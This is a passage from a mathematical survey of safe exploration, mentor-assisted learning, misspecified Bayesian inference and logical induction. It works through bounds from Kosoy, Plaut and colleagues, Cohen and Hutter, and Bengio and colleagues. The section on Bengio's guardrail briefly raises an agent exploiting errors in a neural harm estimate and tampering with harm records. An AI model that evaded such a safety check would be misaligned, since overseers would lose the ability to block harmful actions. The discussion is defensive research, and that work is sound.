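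With discount factor γ, regret as a fraction of the highest possible total reward is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For an agent that plans over about 100 million rounds, these factors are 0.01 and 100. The other factors in the regret bound multiply to 98 with ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and a value of 1 for Kosoy's measure of how harmful recoverable errors can be. If the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be 0.98, close to the worst possible regret of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require planning over nearly a trillion rounds.

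Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. In a bandit environment with ten actions, an advisor that chooses at random meets the conditions for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would earn only the average reward of the ten actions, while Kosoy's agent approaches the reward of the best action.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The agent in the 2024 paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell needs no list of possible environments, but it must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. The assumption of a true hypothesis therefore concerns the mentor instead of the environment. The class must also be simple enough to learn from examples, and the agent must be able to transfer advice between similar situations. If the mentor's action in one situation is safe, taking it in a situation at distance r must add at most L × r to the risk, for some constant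 L. For example, two spots measuring 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks.

The agent learns the mentor's policy from occasional queries and normally follows what it has learned. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor chose the same action in answer to an earlier query in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. Learning limits the number of errors, and this check limits the harm each one can do.

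The rates in the 2025 paper show how the two limits combine. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors and assume that a single number describes each situation, then over T = 1,000,000 rounds the agent makes about T^(3/4), or 32,000, queries and disagrees with the mentor about T^(1/4), or 32, times. It asks for help beyond a distance of T^(−1/2), or 0.001, so each disagreement adds at most 0.001L to the risk. The total is at most about 0.03L, which goes to zero as T grows. The 2024 method lowers the total to about 0.01L but needs around 100,000 queries.

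For situations described by n numbers, the added risk falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, this means about 530,000 queries in a million rounds and an added risk of 0.53L. The guarantee therefore has little practical use unless a few features capture what makes situations similar.

If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, no such method works. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that worst-case regret then approaches 1 for any agent whose query rate goes to zero, so in the worst case catastrophe is nearly certain even with a perfectly safe mentor. In the proof, they divide the range of situations into sections and choose the safe action in each one independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds. At least nine tenths of the sections contain no query, and the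 agent can only guess in those. Each wrong guess has an average risk of 1/40,000. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of survival is roughly one in 77,000.

The catastrophe bounds compare the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so they do not count the reward an agent loses by ending up in worse situations. Plaut and colleagues account for this loss in the 2025 paper by letting the mentor and the agent follow separate paths from the same starting state. The agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and one run satisfies the catastrophe bound for every permitted payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues then choose payoff functions that represent the chances of moving to particular states, which lets them derive a bound on lost reward from the bound on catastrophe.

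The agent's average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of queries then both go to zero, even with infinitely many states and with traps. Kosoy's theorem covers only finitely many states, but it compares the agent with the best policy. The 2025 paper doesn't guarantee that its agent will do better than the mentor, even if the mentor is mediocre.

### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

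A Bayesian agent can also protect itself by giving more attention to hypotheses it considers unlikely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that takes hypotheses from highest posterior weight to lowest until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. The agent then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses.

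Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar process earns 0.5 under all of them, while a new one earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0 respectively. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the two most probable hypotheses and chooses the new process, which earns at least 0.8 under both. With β = 0.99, it considers all three and stays with the familiar process.

A pessimistic agent explores too little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. In each round, the agent draws a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the value the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy each belong to a countable class of models with positive prior weights, and that true rewards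 stay above some positive number. In the limit, the agent's policy is then worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened. For any such event in a chosen complexity class, the designers can choose the hypothesis class and β so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent is not the first to cause it. They don't need to know in advance which event to worry about. The protection ends once the event has happened, for example because the mentor caused it.

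In the floodgate example, β must be at least 1 − 2^−20, or about 0.999999, for the agent to consider the true hypothesis. A value this high also makes the agent cautious about much else. If the class contained a separate flood hypothesis for each of the first 1,000 days, each with weight 2^−20, the agent would close the gate every day. Its total loss would be 1,000, compared with 1 for an informed agent, though this is still far less than the loss from a flood. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the exact agent is intractable, and their performance results give limits without rates.

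### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety check, called a guardrail, that is separate from the agent. The guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The theories the guardrail considers must include the true one.

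The derivation relies on the true theory rarely losing most of its posterior weight. Under the true theory, the expected reciprocal of that weight never rises from one round to the next. A version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

The guardrail keeps a list of every theory whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. The combined weight is at most 1, so the true theory stays on the list as long as its weight is at least α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, its posterior weight is at least α in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. When the true theory is on the list, the highest probability of harm that any listed theory predicts is an upper bound on the true probability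 of harm.

For the floodgate, a prior weight of 2^−20 and δ = 0.01 require α to be below about 9.5 × 10^−9. With α that small, the flood hypothesis stays on the list, and the guardrail blocks the agent from leaving the gate open on day 1,000. A guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses would calculate a risk of one in a million and allow the agent to leave the gate open.

A simpler result holds for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the guardrail need only check the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so it does not guarantee protection at any particular time.

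Bengio and his co-authors tested these guardrails on a simulated agent that had ten actions and died if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so deaths and rewards were both low. With α near one, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging over the theories. Because there were 1,024 equally likely reward vectors, the guarantee does not apply when α is above about 0.001. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was one half.

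The experiment also shows how risk can accumulate over a run even when the risk of each action is limited. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted risks of up to 0.1 per action. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 0.1 risk of death, its chance of dying is 93%. To keep that chance below 1%, the limit per action would have to be 0.0004.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit unnecessary caution and how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the bound. An agent might also learn to exploit those errors. Another difficulty is that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the list is likely to contain both interpretations until the records first become inaccurate. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper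 with them, provided tampering is harm under the true theory.

### Comparing the methods on the two-environment problem

The four approaches respond differently to the choice between left and right. The table assumes that the pessimistic agent and the guardrail treat both environments as plausible, and that harm means ending up with zero reward.

| Approach | First round | Guarantee if its assumptions hold | What it leaves open |
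|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating to an advisor | Delegates | Regret against the best policy goes to zero | Infinitely many states or hypotheses |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | Asks | Average regret against the mentor goes to zero | Doing better than the mentor |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Defers | Value is at least the mentor's in the limit | How long this takes |
| Harm bound alone | Blocks both directions | True harm probability stays below the bound, with high probability | How much reward the agent gives up |

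The approaches that secure a good reward get the missing information from a person who already knows which action to take, or from a policy that already takes it. The type of help also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches the agent and intervenes may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never happen to take those actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

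## When none of the learner's hypotheses is true

Almost every Bayesian regret bound so far assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses about the environment or a mentor is true, which is rarely the case for an agent in the physical world. A few results guarantee accurate forecasts without this assumption, but only for the parts of the environment that follow a computable rule.

### Why the true environment is usually missing

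Some models are wrong because they simplify. For example, van Ommen (2015), in *Better Predictions when Models are Wrong or Underspecified*, describes a medical model in which a drug works better the higher a patient's blood pressure, although the real effect weakens above a certain point. A statistician could fix this model by adding hypotheses, but an agent can't do the same for a model of the whole world, which is too complex for it to describe exactly.

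Even if an agent can sometimes identify a process without simulating it, its designers would still need a hypothesis class that they can write down, that the agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Designers who knew enough to build such a class would have little need for a learning agent.

Even in a small world, all of a learner's hypotheses can be false if the world contains other learners. Suppose two shops set their prices by learning each other's habits, and each considers only hypotheses in which its rival draws prices from a fixed distribution. All of these hypotheses are false, because both shops change how they set prices as they learn. Richer models of the rival don't fully solve the problem. As Gelb notes, if one agent has a perfect model of another, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, since that would include a perfect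 model of itself.

A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. Suppose a navigation service sends drivers down a road only if the forecast chance of a jam there is one half or less, and the road jams whenever the service sends them. A forecast of 0.6 then keeps the road clear, and a forecast of 0.4 causes a jam. If a jam counts as 1 and a clear road as 0, every forecast differs from the outcome by at least one half.

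A reflective oracle offers a theoretical way around this last problem. It is an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. If a probability lies exactly at the threshold in the question, the oracle may answer at random. The navigation service could ask whether the chance of a jam is above one half and get "yes" half the time. The road would then jam half the time, which is consistent with the random answer. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a version of Solomonoff induction whose hypothesis class contains the predictor itself. A program can approach the answers of a suitable oracle in the limit, but there is no guarantee of how close it is at any given time.

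### The hypothesis that Bayesian updating favours

With a finite class of hypotheses, Bayes' rule eventually gives nearly all the weight to the one with the lowest average logarithmic loss. If none of the hypotheses is true, the one with the lowest loss may not be the best one to act on.

Suppose two hypotheses predict each day whether it will rain. The first always gives its prediction a probability of 0.999, and the second always gives 0.8. Over 100 days, the first is right 90 times and the second 80 times.

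| Hypothesis | Correct predictions | Total logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 69.2 |
| Cautious | 80 | 50.0 |

With equal prior weights, the cautious hypothesis finishes with about 200 million times the weight of the bold one. An agent playing the weather game will therefore follow the cautious hypothesis and do 0.1 a day worse than if it followed the bold one. The bold hypothesis leads to better decisions, but its overconfidence results in a prediction loss of 6.9 on each mistake.

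The philosophical paper *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019) makes the same point about a scientist who wants the hypothesis with the smallest expected maximum error on future data. This is generally not the hypothesis that gives the data the highest probability. The paper discusses a more general update that works like Hedge, with a loss suited to the purpose. With one unit of loss per wrong call and Hedge's η set to 1, the bold hypothesis would finish with about 22,000 times the weight of the cautious one. The weights can then measure how plausible it is that each hypothesis is the best one for the purpose, but they no longer measure how likely it is to be true.

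A misspecified learner's forecasts may also never settle. In an example from Gelb, a learner applies Laplace's rule to coin flips that come in blocks of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the first seven flips, its forecast for heads is 0.67, and the next eight flips are all tails. Its forecast for heads is then 0.35, and the next 16 flips are all heads. A learner that always predicts whichever side it forecasts as more probable is wrong for roughly the first third of every long block.

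### A mixture that predicts well and classifies badly

In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Peter Grünwald and John Langford constructed a case in which a Bayesian learner, however much data it sees, makes more classification errors than it would by following one of the classifiers in its class.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Half of the items to classify are easy and half are hard. One good classifier gets every easy item and 60% of the hard ones right. A billion poor classifiers also get every easy item right, but guess independently on the hard ones. Each classifier corresponds to a hypothesis that assigns probability 0.8 to the label the classifier chooses.

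| Forecaster | Error rate | Average logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good classifier | 20% | 0.500 |
| One poor classifier | 25% | 0.570 |
| Average of all the poor classifiers | 25% | 0.458 |

The average has the lowest loss because the poor classifiers agree on easy items and split evenly on hard ones. Its forecasts are therefore confident on easy items and close to one half on hard ones, while the good classifier is equally confident on both.

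Suppose the good classifier has half the prior weight and the poor ones share the rest. After 100 items with typical results, the poor classifiers together have about 68 times the weight of the good one. Most of this weight belongs to classifiers that were right on past hard items by chance, which doesn't make them more accurate on the next one. The learner's error rate is therefore close to 25%.

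With a fixed number of poor classifiers, the good one eventually outweighs them because its loss is lower than any of theirs. But if there are infinitely many poor classifiers and their prior weights shrink slowly enough, there will always be enough that fit the data well by chance to outweigh the good one. The mixture bound holds throughout. The learner even has a lower logarithmic loss than the good classifier, so measuring its prediction loss wouldn't reveal the problem.

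One proposed fix is to lower the learning rate. Before updating, the learner raises each probability to a power η below 1, so that each observation changes the weights less. With η = 1, a hard item multiplies the poor classifiers' combined weight by 0.500 on average and the good classifier's weight by a typical factor of 0.459. With η = 0.3, these factors become 0.776 and 0.792. The good classifier now gains about 2% relative to the others with each hard item, and after 2,000 items it has roughly 500 million times their combined weight. Adding poor classifiers doesn't change this result if their combined prior weight stays the same.

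The right learning rate η depends on the problem. SafeBayes, which van Ommen applies to linear regression, learns it from the data. He reports that standard methods can fail dramatically when the model is wrong, while the alternatives he presents still perform well. However, a lower η would not help in the example of the bold and cautious hypotheses. Their weights would change more slowly, but the cautious hypothesis would still end up with most of the weight because its loss is lower.

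### A bad policy with low regret under every hypothesis

The problem is not confined to Bayesian updating. A guarantee of low regret under every hypothesis in a class also allows very bad behaviour outside it, as an example by Matolcsi shows. Action X costs nothing and action Y costs 1, whatever the agent observes. Consider this policy:

- Play Y for as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.
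- After the first break in the pattern, play X forever.

Suppose the class contains only environments whose observations are independent draws, with a fixed chance b of a 1. The policy always plays Y in the first round. It plays Y in the second round with probability 1 − b, in the third with probability (1 − b)b, and so on. The expected number of bad moves is therefore

(2 − b)/(1 − b + b²).

For a fair coin this is 2. (Matolcsi gives the fair coin as the worst case, but the value is about 2.15 when b is 0.27.) The same limit holds if the chance of a 1 depends on the action, because the agent takes only Y until the pattern breaks. The regret never exceeds 2.2, however long the run, so the average regret goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class. If the observations do alternate, the agent plays Y in every round, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is 10,000.

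A little noise in the environment doesn't necessarily prevent this failure. Matolcsi describes a version that keeps playing Y as long as, after n rounds, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n pairs of neighbouring observations are equal. A slightly noisy alternating sequence can meet both conditions for a long time, though independent draws are very unlikely to.

Adding the alternating sequence to the class rules out this policy. But a similar policy can fail on another regular sequence that has very low probability under every hypothesis in the larger class, such as one with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square larger than 1.

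The example shows that the regret bound alone can't rule out such a policy, though Matolcsi himself finds it contrived and one could object that nobody would design it. Anyone who expects good behaviour outside the class therefore needs to know more about how the agent chooses its policy.

A Bayes-optimal agent never plays Y, even if no hypothesis is true, provided that observations are independent of the agent's actions in every hypothesis and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence positive probability. This is because replacing Y with X after any history would lower the agent's expected loss without changing its later observations.

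### A Bayes-optimal agent misled by false messages

This protection disappears if some hypotheses allow actions to influence later observations. In another of Matolcsi's examples, Y still adds 1 more to the agent's loss than X does, and each observed 1 adds 10. The agent doesn't know that its actions have no effect on the observations. The observations repeatedly spell out, in Morse code, the claim that if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, it will then observe 1,000 zeros.

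The agent complies, but the zeros don't come. It then receives a new message with an apology for the lie and a promise of 10,000 zeros if it plays Y until round 10,000. When that promise also proves false, the agent receives another message with a larger promise.

Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior, which must have the following features.

- For each promise, the prior gives substantial weight to a hypothesis that the earlier promises are false and this one is true. If each of these hypotheses has as much weight as all the later ones together, for example because the weights halve each time, the current promise always has a probability of about one half.
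- Every other hypothesis must give the messages a very low probability, so that their appearance almost rules it out. This includes any hypothesis in which the agent gets the zeros by doing the opposite of what the message asks.

Suppose that playing Y in round t costs 1 now and, if the promise is true, saves 10 in about round 10t. With a probability of one half and a discount factor of γ, the agent complies as long as

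5 × γ^(9t) > 1.

For γ = 0.9999, a planning horizon of about 10,000 rounds, this holds until round 1,788. A more patient agent complies for proportionally longer, and its average regret, with each round weighted by the discount factor, stays near 0.16 as γ approaches 1.

None of the hypotheses contains a trap, because every effect they predict ends after a limited time. The class can therefore be learnable, and the agent's policy can have low regret under every hypothesis in it. The agent fails because the real environment, in which every promise is false, is outside the class.

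The prior is unusual. Under Solomonoff's prior, the hypothesis that doing the opposite of the message is rewarded would be about as simple as the hypothesis that complying is rewarded, so Matolcsi expects such failures to be less likely. He is unsure whether an agent that maximizes expected reward with such a prior would learn to always play X.

### Dutch-booking Bayesians

A false assumption about causes can also make an agent lose repeatedly. In a thought experiment from Gelb's 2025 sequence on infra-Bayesianism, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, A and B. The answers are independent, and each is "yes" with probability one half. Omega asks a Bayesian called Bob one of them, and Bob can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

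Bob assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer. Whatever probabilities he assigns, either "yes" or "no" must then have a chance of at least one half once he hears the question. He expects to win at least

0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05

by betting on the more probable answer, so he never refuses.

But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets. Omega asks a question that Bob would get wrong, if there is one. Suppose Bob would bet "yes" on both questions.

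| Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes | No | B | −$1 |
| No | Yes | A | −$1 |
| No | No | Either | −$1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob's expected payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round. Any other pair of planned bets gives the same result. Bob may notice that the answer is usually "no" and switch his bets, but Omega will predict the switch.

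A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Bob's bets don't strictly guarantee one, because he wins a quarter of the rounds, but after 100 rounds he is almost certain to be behind. Gelb concludes that Bob must either give up his causal assumption or keep losing. If Bob's class included the hypothesis that his bets are wrong three times in four, he could learn to refuse them. The example therefore shows that leaving out that hypothesis loses him money, not that Bayesian updating fails with every class. Bob would also win $0.05 a round on average if he could choose his bets by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict.

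An infra-Bayesian agent would refuse the bets because it judges each option by its worst expected payoff over a set of probability distributions. The worst expected payoff is zero for refusing and negative for every plan to bet.

### Predicting every second bit

These failures raise the question of whether a learner with a very broad hypothesis class would at least pick up simple regularities. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) describes a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule and may be uncomputable. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits. Solomonoff induction has no true hypothesis for such a sequence, because its class contains no description of the odd bits.

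This setting also covers many practical problems. A program that labels images of letters needs a rule for the label given the image, but not a model of which images people will send. Van Ommen calls a model underspecified if it describes only part of the data in this way.

The mixture bound doesn't settle the question because it limits only the total loss. Suppose a hypothesis follows the rule on even bits and gives each odd bit a probability of one half. Its total logarithmic loss over 1,000 pairs of bits is 693. If the mixture predicts the odd bits slightly better than chance, so that its loss on them is 593, the bound still allows a loss of 100 or more on the even bits.

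Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized version of Solomonoff induction learns the rule anyway, with its probability for the correct even bit going to 1. The theorem covers any computable rule that predicts infinitely many of the bits, abstains on the others and is never wrong when it predicts. The proof bounds the combined weight of the programs that get a predicted bit wrong. Because the rule is computable, one can detect the first mistake in a program's output and cut the output off there. The combined weight is therefore at most a constant times the weight of the programs that print exactly the cut-off string and stop. That weight goes to zero relative to the weight of all programs that agree with the sequence so far. This last step uses a result by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky that was unpublished at the time.

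Normalization matters because some of Solomonoff's programs stop producing output, so the mixture assigns some probability to the sequence ending. For example, it might assign 0.300 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.699 to no further bits. Normalization divides each bit's probability by the total for both bits, which raises the probability of the correct one to 0.997. Without this step, the probability of the correct bit at even positions does not converge to 1 on some sequences. Normalization affects prediction loss but not a decision to bet on the more probable bit, because it leaves the ratio of the two bits' probabilities unchanged.

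An agent that bets on the even bits this way will therefore make only finitely many mistakes, even though none of its hypotheses is true. The theorem doesn't give a bound on the number of mistakes. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that the total shortfall from probability 1 might be bounded by the length of the shortest program for the rule, up to a constant factor, but leave the question open.

### When the rule is noisy

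Suppose that each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, independently of everything else, while the odd bits remain arbitrary. Ideally, the forecast for 0 would converge to 0.8. Lattimore and colleagues listed the stochastic case as an open problem in 2011. Matolcsi conjectured in 2023 that the forecast does converge, but thought this would be hard to prove.

Kusum has since proved convergence for Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. Both have the same loss on the odd bits, so those losses cancel, and the mixture bound limits the excess loss on the even bits. The comparison works because the reflective class contains every hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts. Ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks this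 property, and Kusum states that the result does not resolve the original question, so the noisy case remains open for the ordinary predictor.

The reflective result also has a finite bound. If the rule's description and a fixed constant add up to B bits, the expected sum of squared forecast errors on the even bits is at most (B ln 2)/2. Suppose B = 1,000 and an agent calls each even bit, receiving a reward of 1 when it is right. A wrong call requires a forecast error of at least 0.3, so the expected number of wrong calls is at most 3,851 over an unlimited run. Each wrong call lowers the expected reward by 0.6, which limits the total regret to about 2,310. If the rule has no noise, the agent makes at most 1,000 wrong calls on any sequence. These numbers are only illustrative because the constant is unknown.

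Kusum extends the theorem to rules that give a range instead of a single probability, such as a rule that the chance of rain on a windy day is between 0.6 and 0.8. The forecasts then approach that range, whatever the process does within it.

The same method prevents persistent bias. In the earlier example of alternating weather, a Bayesian agent with two false hypotheses forecast a 0.51 chance of rain before every dry day. A hypothesis that copied those forecasts but lowered the chance of rain whenever it was near 0.51 could reduce logarithmic loss by up to 0.227 each dry day. If this correction took 100 bits to describe, including the constant, the mixture bound would limit the total reduction to 69.3. The reflective predictor could therefore repeat that error on at most about 305 days. The agent with two hypotheses can repeat it forever because its class doesn't contain the correction.

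All these results concern sequences that the agent's actions do not affect. They give no guarantee for the agent that received the false messages, whose hypotheses also predict what would happen if it acted differently.

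## Logical induction and actions never taken

A logical inductor can also learn patterns without a true hypothesis and, unlike a predictor with a reflective oracle, it can run on an ordinary computer. Its forecasts are the prices of a market in which traders profit from any pattern the prices miss. But no trader can profit from a bet about an action the agent never takes, so a wrong estimate of that action's reward can last forever.

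### Prices for sentences

Someone who has a program for computing π may still be unsure of its 87,653rd digit. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. If one sentence implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and in logic any sentence implies a true one. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a weaker requirement that a computer can meet.

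Each day, the reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. A deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, outputs a growing list of proven sentences. A trader is a rule that turns the prices so far into orders to buy or sell shares. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some power of n.

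A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, if a sentence were true exactly when its own price was below 0.5, a trader could profit at every price by buying below 0.5 and selling at 0.5 or above. A continuous trader might instead buy 0.5 − p shares at price p, and sell if this number is negative. This trader does nothing at a price of 0.5, so there is at least one price at which it makes no profit.

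### The ban on unbounded profit

On each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false that fits the proofs published so far. The trader exploits the market if, over the whole run, these values are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. A proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, all of which it would lose if the sentence were false. On day 10 its ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10. From then on it gains $0.50 a day, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. It never risked more than $4.50 and its profit has no limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

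Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines the orders of many traders into those of one large trader, adding traders as the days pass. Because the orders are continuous, there are always prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain from trading, and the algorithm uses these as the market prices.

No trader needs a complete description of the world. A trader based on a single pattern can bet on just the sentences that fit it.

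### What a logical inductor learns

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least $0.20 each time at limited risk. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

The market often gives true sentences high prices long before the deductive process proves them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program proves the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2". The price of the nth sentence on day n goes to 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take far longer than n days. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than 1 − ε, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least ε.

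When no efficient method can predict which sentences are true, the prices settle at the frequency of true sentences. For example, suppose each sentence in a sequence states that some very remote digit of π is a 7. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows.

Logical inductors are also calibrated. Among sentences priced near 0.8, the proportion of true ones converges to about 0.8 if it converges at all. Similarly, if an efficient rule uses the prices to select sentences, the bias on those sentences (the average difference between price and truth value) converges to zero if it converges at all. However, the proportion may never settle. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and an unpredictable digit determines whether each cluster is all true or all false. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for every sentence.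 After a cluster of a million true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true. If the next ten million are false, that proportion falls to 10% or less. Here the theorem guarantees only that the bias keeps returning to near zero. If the market can learn whether each selected sentence is true before it must price the next, the bias converges to zero.

This is enough for some decisions that don't affect outcomes. For example, someone might cover a market stall whenever the price of rain is above a threshold. We can select the days when they cover it, if we smooth the threshold slightly to keep the selection continuous. If the weather on each of those days becomes known in time, the prices on those days are unbiased in the limit, as decision calibration requires.

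Another theorem covers bit sequences about which the deductive process reveals nothing. For some constant C > 0, the limiting prices give every finite sequence at least C times the probability it has under the universal semimeasure, which is Levin's mixture over all semicomputable distributions. By the argument for the mixture bound, the total logarithmic loss of the limiting prices exceeds the mixture's by at most ln(1/C). However, the theorem doesn't give the value of C, and it applies only to the limiting prices, which no computer finishes computing.

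### Guarantees without useful rates

These guarantees are asymptotic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on day 23, because prices on any finite number of days do not affect whether it meets the criterion. The criterion also permits any finite profit. A trader that gains a billion dollars from the market's mistakes does not count as exploiting it, provided that the gains eventually stop.

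Particular algorithms might do better than the criterion requires, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as "ultimately impractical" and its convergence bounds as poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. By contrast, the Bayesian mixture bound applies from the first observation, and one can calculate it from the prior.

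### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Suppose that in every round an agent can take either $5 or $10, and its reward is the amount it takes. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected reward given each action, and takes the action with the higher estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant (2017) shows that this agent may take the $5 forever.

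The estimates are ratios of prices. For example, the market's probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes it is

price of "takes 10 and gets 10" / price of "takes 10".

If these prices are 0.00001 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.01. If the agent otherwise expects nothing from taking the $10, it values that action at $10 × 0.01 = $0.10, so it takes the $5.

A trader who knows that taking the $10 yields $10 can make a conditional bet by buying one share of "takes 10 and gets 10" and selling 0.01 shares of "takes 10". At the prices above, this bet costs nothing. If the agent took the $10, the trader would gain $0.99. When the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false and the trader neither gains nor loses money.

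Garrabrant imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. With illustrative numbers, a round goes as follows.

1. The wealthy trader bets that the reward will be 5 if the agent takes the $5 and close to 0 if it takes the $10. No other trader is rich enough to move these estimates much.
2. The agent compares the estimates and takes the $5.
3. The bets about the $5 were accurate, so the wealthy trader loses nothing on them. The bets about the $10 have no effect.
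4. The wealthy trader has as much money as before and repeats its bets in the next round.

The agent correctly predicts both its action and its reward, yet its regret is $5 a round, or $50,000 after 10,000 rounds. It has the same problem as the short-sighted agent that never tries action B.

This can happen even though the market learns logical relations. "Takes 10 and gets 10" is true exactly when "takes 10" is true, and a theorem guarantees that the difference between their prices goes to zero. Here the difference is 0.00099. But because the agent never takes the $10, both prices can go to zero while the first stays at 0.01 times the second.

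Not every logical inductor fails in this way. A commenter on the post notes that a market would handle this example if it gave probability 1 to everything already proven and kept logically related prices consistent. The rule that taking $10 earns $10 is easy to prove, so the two prices would be equal. The commenter adds that the real concern is decisions whose consequences the agent can't prove in time and has to learn from experience. Another proposal was to add traders who bet that every action has some chance of occurring, but this doesn't help because the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10.

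### Forced exploration

Garrabrant considers an agent that takes each action with a small probability ε regardless of the estimates, using a pseudorandom rule that the market can't predict. The agent now sometimes takes the $10, and each time it does, anyone who sold the conditional bet at 0.01 loses $0.99, so the wealthy trader can't keep the estimate low forever. The agent converges to taking the $10 except when it explores. With ε = 0.01, it still takes the $5 in one round out of a hundred, which costs it $500 over 10,000 rounds.

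It could also explore less and less often. If it explores in round n with probability 1/n, the expected number of exploratory rounds in the first N is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which is about 10 for 10,000 rounds and 14 for a million. The average cost goes to zero, and the agent never stops exploring altogether. With probability 1/n² instead, it would explore fewer than two times on average in an unlimited run, and a wrong estimate could survive.

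The agent learns very little from such rare exploration. If it explores with probability 1/n in round n and then picks one of 100 actions at random, it needs about 10^43 rounds before it can expect to have tried each action once by exploring. Garrabrant claims convergence for a constant ε, so a shrinking exploration rate would need a separate proof.

His first objection to exploring is that a bad action can be disastrous. A shrinking exploration rate delays the disaster but doesn't prevent it. If one of ten actions is fatal, an agent that explores at random with probability 1/n in round n has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. That is far higher than if it explored in 1% of rounds, but both chances go to zero as the run continues.

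### Exploratory and deliberate actions

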